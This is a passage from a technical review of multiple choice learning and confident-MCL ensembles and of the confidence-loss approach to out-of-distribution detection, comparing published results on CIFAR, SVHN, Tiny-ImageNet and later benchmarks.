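| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 7.53% | 7.52% | 7.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGGNet-16 | 31.08% | 29.29% | 28.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 34.47% | 29.73% | 27.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | GoogLeNet | 25.65% | 25.97% | 24.42% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | VGGNet-16 | 40.63% | 40.88% | 38.59% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 38.03% | 39.17% | 36.94% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 32.77% | 33.06% | 31.65% |

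CMCL clearly helped the VGGNets and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and the ResNets on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet it did worse with all three designs, although only the ResNet gap of 1.14 points is large compared with the variation between runs. CMCL also did worse in a separate CIFAR-10 test with five 18-layer ResNets, with an error of 10.83% against 10.18%.

The CIFAR-100 results conflict with those of Mun and colleagues, who found that CMCL performed worse with both of their designs. They only tested up to K = 3, which may explain part of the difference, but the networks and training schedules also differed.

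The way Kim and colleagues chose K may also have hurt CMCL's results. They picked the K with the best combination of oracle error and top-1 error, so a lower oracle error could make up for a higher top-1 error.

Auxiliary-class MCL, the variant described earlier, adds a "not mine" class. A dog specialist that sees an airplane learns to choose that class, whereas CMCL would train it to split its probability evenly. The specialist's near-certainty does no harm because the program deletes the extra class before averaging.

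The method also fixes each class's specialists early in training, after five epochs in these experiments. This works only if the models specialize by class label. The method would be harder to apply to question answering, where the useful division may be by type of question.

The new method had the lowest top-1 error in all nine rows. In a smaller comparison with ensemble methods from outside the MCL family, it did best in three of four tests. These results need some discounting, because new methods in this literature tend to do best in their inventors' own tests. *Versatile Multiple Choice Learning and Its Application to Vision Computing* reported in 2019 that its learned choice network outperformed earlier MCL methods. When Kim and colleagues tested it two years later, it did worse than CMCL in all nine cases. The 2018 and 2021 tests in which CMCL was beaten also come from papers that proposed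 a replacement for it.

### Does forcing members to differ help?

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested the broader idea behind specialisation, but not CMCL itself. They trained 574 ensembles with four versions of a training term that could reward or discourage disagreement between members.

Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, an ensemble of three 18-layer ResNets scored 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.10% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.16% with a strong one.

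Their explanation starts from the fact that an ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a measure of how much they differ. Making the members differ more therefore helps only if this measure rises by more than their average loss. Large networks are all confident and correct on most images, and they can differ on those images only if at least one becomes less confident or wrong. Training also can't restrict the disagreement to images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which their ensemble members disagreed more.

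CMCL avoids part of this problem, because a non-specialist that predicts a uniform distribution lowers the average's confidence without voting for a wrong class. But it still loses correct answers that those members could have learned to give. The CIFAR results fit this account fairly well. In both the 2017 and 2021 tests, CMCL's largest gains were with ResNets, whose independent ensembles had the highest errors. GoogLeNets, whose independent ensembles had the lowest errors, gained little or lost in 2021. The Tiny-ImageNet results don't fit, since ResNets lost the most there and their independent ensemble was not the weakest.

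Abe and colleagues also compared more than 1,000 ensembles built from separately trained networks. Mixing different designs helped slightly, but using more accurate networks helped far more, even though their predictions were more alike.

### Multiple choice learning since 2023

Recent work has mostly returned to MCL's original purpose of offering several plausible answers. It also has other ways of dealing with overconfidence.

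Letzelter and colleagues introduced Resilient MCL in 2023 for tasks such as locating sounds. It gives each output a separate score, trained to estimate the probability that this output will be the winner, which an MCL specialist's prediction leaves out. In the earlier truck example, a member responsible for birds and frogs gave bird a probability of 0.75, although the two classes together had a true probability of only 0.004. Multiplying by a score of 0.004 corrects this to 0.003. The member can keep its specialised answer, whereas CMCL, in Letzelter and colleagues' view, makes the outputs less diverse.

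Other work changes how examples are assigned to members. Perera, Letzelter and colleagues (2024), in *Annealed Multiple Choice Learning*, argue that picking a single winner from the start can leave some members permanently unused. Their method lets every member learn from each example, with a weight proportional to exp(−loss/T), and gradually lowers the temperature T. If two members have losses of 0.5 and 1.5, their weights are about 0.52 and 0.48 at T = 10, and 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1. By T = 0.1, the better member gets almost all the weight. In CMCL's terms, lowering T moves training from K = M towards K = 1.

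Letzelter and colleagues use this schedule in their language-model version of MCL, published at ICML 2026. The members are low-rank adapters, small sets of weights added to a shared model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The shared model stays frozen, so specialising can't erase its general knowledge. They also tried a simpler rule that gives the losing adapters a small weight on the correct answer, the opposite of CMCL's push towards uniform predictions.

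*Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (2026) likewise trains competing adapters in a frozen language model and computes an uncertainty score, such as entropy, for each one. *Winner-takes-all for Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Cortes, Rehm and Letzelter, 2025) applies MCL to predict several possible futures of a time series.

The recommender system by Castres Saint Martin and colleagues comes closest to CMCL's aim, because it merges its specialists' predictions into one ranked list. It uses annealed assignment and ranks each product by the highest score any specialist gives it. On three sets of Amazon reviews, it was best on 11 of 12 measures. It also beat a version of the same model that trained every specialist on every example, but that version is a weak stand-in for an independent ensemble. Its members shared most of their network and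 ended up pointing in identical directions, so it was roughly as accurate as one model.

Recommendation also suits merging specialists. Merging works best when the specialists' groups of answers have about the same total probability, which is impossible for a clear photograph but feasible when many products are plausible. With three specialists, for example, each won between 32.0% and 34.4% of the test cases.

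Even here, merging the specialists' outputs lost most of the value of specialising. When Castres Saint Martin and colleagues instead let a selector that knew the right product choose the specialist, a standard ranking score for the top five recommendations rose by between 53% and 94%, depending on the dataset.

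## Using the same penalty to detect unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with ten classes has to divide its probability among those ten, even when the image belongs to none of them. Kimin Lee and his co-authors also used CMCL's uniformity penalty to make a single classifier divide its probability close to evenly when an image is unlike any in its training data, so that a system can flag the image.

### A side finding with house numbers

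The 2017 CMCL paper contained a hint that this might work. Kimin Lee and colleagues trained ensembles only on CIFAR-10 photographs and then ran them on SVHN, whose digits belong to none of the ten classes. The CMCL members gave high-entropy predictions, which the group called somewhat surprising. The MCL members stayed overconfident, and so did an independent ensemble, even though it had the advantages of averaging its five networks and training them on images altered to fool them.

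Each CMCL member may make low-confidence predictions on digits because the penalty has trained it to do so on most CIFAR-10 images. The members of an independent ensemble get no such training.

The evidence is a set of entropy histograms, which show that a CMCL member made much less confident predictions on digits than the other networks did. The histograms don't give a detector's error rate, which depends on the entropy cut-off and how many familiar images exceed it. A detector using a single member would wrongly flag many familiar images, because the member's entropy is also high on the CIFAR-10 classes it doesn't specialise in.

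A usable detector would have to check whether any member is confident, or use the average prediction. With five members and K = 1, the highest average probability on a familiar image can reach only 0.28, but that is still well above the 0.10 when all five predictions are uniform. The paper tests neither option, and SVHN is its only set of unfamiliar images.

### Calibration is not detection

Calibration and out-of-distribution detection both concern confidence, but a classifier can do well at one and badly at the other. A calibrated classifier is right 30% of the time when it gives a probability of 30%. The usual test looks only at familiar images. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

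Expected calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

Detection only requires familiar images to score higher than unfamiliar ones. An ensemble that gave every familiar image a top probability of 0.28 and every unfamiliar image 0.10 would separate the two perfectly, but if it classified 85% of the familiar images correctly, its calibration error would be 57 percentage points. A classifier could also be perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10 and still give every house number a top probability of 0.99, because the calibration test includes no house numbers.

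### One classifier, trained on outside images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, applied the penalty to a single network. The paper appeared at ICLR 2018, and its "confidence loss" is

E_in[−log P(y|x)] + β E_out[KL(U‖P(·|x))].

The first term is the average cross-entropy on labelled familiar images. The second is the average uniformity penalty on outliers, which are images from outside the training classes. Unlike in CMCL, no network learns to classify the images used for the penalty.

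After training, the detector accepts an image if the highest class probability reaches a threshold δ. Lee and colleagues set δ so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar test images, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it rejected. They trained 13-layer VGGNets with either SVHN or CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the other as the outliers. TinyImageNet (varied objects) and LSUN (ten kinds of scene) supplied unfamiliar test images that the networks had not trained on.

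| Familiar data | Unfamiliar test images | Ordinary training | Penalty on real outliers | Penalty on generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% (same source as training outliers) | 90.1% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% (same source as training outliers) | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
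| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

The penalty worked almost perfectly when SVHN was the familiar data and CIFAR-10 supplied the training outliers. CIFAR-10 photographs are far more varied than SVHN's digits, and almost any photograph looks unlike a close-up of a house number. When the two datasets were swapped, the network rejected nearly every digit but slightly fewer LSUN scenes than it did without the penalty. All of its training outliers were digits, so it could satisfy the penalty by learning to recognise digits, which taught it nothing about scenes such as bedrooms or churches.

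### Generating outliers near the edge of the data

Nobody can collect examples of everything a classifier might encounter. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the outliers most useful for training, and argued that these lie close to the familiar data. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they first trained a classifier with 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide, and it stayed overconfident near the familiar points. When they instead scattered 100 outliers over a square 40 units wide, the classifier was confident nowhere in the larger square except on the familiar points.

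For images, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make the outliers. A GAN has a generator G, which produces images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Their version adds the uniformity penalty to the usual GAN objective:

min over G, max over D of β E_G[KL(U‖P(·|x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))].

The first term rewards the generator for images on which the classifier is already unsure. The last rewards it for images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones, which keeps them close to the training data. Together they should push the generated images towards the edge of the familiar data. Training then alternates between three updates:

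1. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones.
2. The generator learns to lower the objective above.
3. The classifier learns the labels of real images and takes the penalty on generated ones.

The paper says this procedure always lowers the objective and must therefore converge. That can't be right, because the discriminator's update is designed to raise the objective.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, training with generated outliers raised the rejection rate for LSUN images from 14.0% to 39.1%, though the detector still accepted about six in ten. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.39%, compared with 80.14% for ordinary training.

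The method was also tuned using real outliers. The group used 1,000 images from each test dataset to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate, and then reported the best test result. Although the generator was trained without outside images, these results still depended on knowing which outliers to expect.

In an appendix's tests on familiar images, the penalty improved calibration, but less than temperature scaling, a much simpler method that divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. On CIFAR-10, training with the generator lowered the expected calibration error from 18.45% to 14.62%, temperature scaling alone lowered it to 7.07%, and the two together lowered it to 6.19%. On SVHN, training with the generator lowered the error only from 5.30% to 5.13%, temperature scaling alone lowered it to 2.80%, and the two together lowered it to 1.39%.

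### How the detector relates to CMCL

The ICLR paper cites CMCL as one of two recent papers that minimised a similar loss "for different purposes", which doesn't establish that its method descends directly from CMCL. It adds that the examples on which to apply the penalty were already available in those two papers, but may not be available to a detector.

Slides from KAIST's Algorithmic Intelligence Lab present the ICLR method as the way to train confident networks and list CMCL as an application, although CMCL came out first. The two papers share two authors and use the same penalty, but neither source says that the SVHN finding led to the detector.

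The slides' other application is hierarchical novelty detection, a 2018 method by Kibok Lee, Kimin Lee and others. Instead of only rejecting an unfamiliar object, it assigns the object to the closest known category in a taxonomy, so it should at least label an unknown breed of dog as "dog". The test used 1,000 known ImageNet classes under 396 broader categories, with the remaining 21,000 or so classes available as novel ones. At the same accuracy on known classes, the method was usually more accurate on novel ones than DARTS, an earlier method.

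### Scoring internal features instead

Later in 2018, Kimin Lee's group found a detector that worked better without the penalty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, left the classifier's training unchanged and looked at its internal features f(x). They computed the average features μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, then scored an image by its distance from the nearest class:

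M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. An image can get a high class probability because it lies far from the boundary between two classes, even if it lies far from every training image. The distance score can detect such images.

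The full method also adds a small perturbation to each image and combines scores from several layers. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the basic score rejected 54.51% of SVHN images, and the full method rejected 96.42%. ODIN, an earlier detector that adjusts the class probabilities, rejected 86.55%.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the method rejected 90.9% of LSUN images, compared with 45.6% for ODIN. That result again relied on tuning with 1,000 real outliers. When the group instead tuned both methods on artificially altered training images, the figures fell to 56.6% and 31.6%. The paper says its method can be tuned this way "while maintaining its performance". That holds for some pairs of datasets, but not for this one.

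The group also reports that its new detector typically performed better on an ordinary classifier than ODIN did on one trained with the confidence loss. Using the new detector on a classifier trained with the confidence loss improved results further.

Switching to a better classifier might have improved detection as much as the generator did. In these experiments, a 34-layer ResNet with ordinary training rejected 45.4% of LSUN images using only its highest class probability, compared with the earlier 39.1%. That ResNet classified 93.67% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the VGGNets in the ICLR paper were right only about 80% of the time.

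### Outlier Exposure: the same loss with better data

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, 2018) went back to real outliers but used a much more varied collection. They trained their CIFAR and SVHN classifiers with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset of images from the web. They credit the ICLR paper for the loss and don't cite CMCL. They minimise the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction, which has the same gradient as KL(U‖P), so the main change is the data.

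Their error measure differs from Lee's. It is the percentage of familiar images wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the real outliers. Outlier Exposure cut this rate from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. These figures are averages over several kinds of outliers, none of which were used to tune the method.

Under the same rule, Lee's generator did poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one network using the released code with its default settings and tested it on every kind of outlier, instead of tuning a network for each. False alarms on CIFAR-10 rose from 32.3% with ordinary training to 37.3% with the generator. AUROC, the probability that the network rates a random outlier as more suspicious than a random familiar image, improved slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%, where guessing scores 50%. Fine-tuning the generator-trained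 network with Outlier Exposure lowered false alarms to 11.8% and raised AUROC to 97.2%.

The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. Cutting the collection to 50,000 images barely hurt detection. A CIFAR-10 classifier detected unfamiliar inputs better with outliers from 30 CIFAR-100 classes than from 10, but going from 30 to 50 added almost nothing. Familiar images with added noise didn't work as outliers, and a CIFAR-100 classifier gained hardly anything from CIFAR-10 outliers.

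That last result is a reason to be cautious about the 2017 side finding. A CMCL member's "outliers" also come from at most ten CIFAR-10 classes. This seems to have been enough to keep its confidence low on house numbers, but it might not be enough for photographs of new objects.

### Confidence far from the data

The ICLR paper assumed that uncertainty learned near the edge of the data would spread outwards. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue that it usually doesn't. Their argument concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. As an input moves away from the data, each class's raw score in such a network eventually becomes a straight-line function of distance. Unless two classes tie for the steepest line, the gap between the highest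 score and the others grows without limit, and that class's probability approaches 1.

The group confirmed this in two dimensions. When they trained the classifier with outliers placed close around the familiar data, it became highly confident about many points further out. Training on outliers from the whole test area removed the problem. The proof doesn't carry over directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but high-confidence regions can still exist within that range.

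Vernekar and colleagues also found that the generator covered only part of the edge, even in two dimensions. The ICLR paper's toy demonstration had looked better, but its classifier had trained on outliers before the generator started, and in a real application the generator is supposed to supply those outliers.

### Where these detectors stand in 2026

Researchers still use Outlier Exposure as a baseline, and it still has trouble when outliers resemble the familiar data. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested it on photographs of apple leaves that were either healthy or had one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 varied images from ImageNet-O. The table gives AUROC for three kinds of unfamiliar image, as well as balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy over the five leaf classes.

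| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Extra "outlier" class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

Outlier Exposure did much better than ordinary training, which did worse than guessing on cars and flowers. Outlier Exposure was weakest on flowers, the images most like leaves, and energy fine-tuning did better there. Energy fine-tuning trains the network to separate familiar images from outliers by −log Σ exp(raw score). This quantity keeps information about the overall size of the raw scores, which is lost when they are converted to probabilities.

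Shah excludes the extra-class method from the ranking, treating it as an approximate upper bound because it relies on labelled outliers. This looks too strict, since Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning trained on the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers. The comparison is also confounded, because the extra-class network started from different weights and used a different loss.

Earlier evidence conflicts on whether an extra class helps. Vernekar and colleagues recommended one after their two-dimensional tests, while Hendrycks and colleagues found it less competitive than the uniformity loss. In the ICLR paper, a CIFAR-10 network with an extra class rejected 99.6% of the digits used as its training outliers but 0.0% of LSUN images. The variety of the outliers may explain much of the difference in results, since Shah's came from many classes and the ICLR paper's were all digits.

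Difficult outliers are also a problem on larger datasets. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested Outlier Exposure with 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as training outliers. The false-positive rate was 69.17% at the usual 95% true-positive rate. The paper's own method reduced this to 63.57%, but its AUROC was five points lower than Outlier Exposure's.

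A varied set of outliers isn't always available. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines by sound, where recordings of healthy machines are plentiful but faults are rare. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions in the familiar data, and that learning to handle many kinds of outlier can lower accuracy on familiar inputs. It builds artificial outliers from the network's features instead.

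Tests can also overstate how well these methods work if the training and test outliers come from the same source, as happened with the 99.8% for digits in the ICLR paper. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) prevents this by drawing the two sets from separate groups of datasets. It describes Outlier Exposure as allowing overlap, but Hendrycks and colleagues required the two sets to be disjoint.

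*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. A classifier learns only the features that help separate its own classes, so an unfamiliar object's features can resemble those of a familiar class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

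Limiting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average for networks trained on ImageNet. But finding those features required examples of the outliers, and the best features for one kind of outlier made other kinds harder to detect.

Li and colleagues argue that Outlier Exposure doesn't solve the underlying problem either. Training on outliers pushes a network to learn features that its own classes don't require, so the dog example applies to it less directly. But the uniformity penalty still trains the network to give unfamiliar inputs the same output as ambiguous ones. A classifier for cats and dogs should give 50–50 on a blurred photograph that could be either animal, and the penalty trains it to give 50–50 on an airplane as well.
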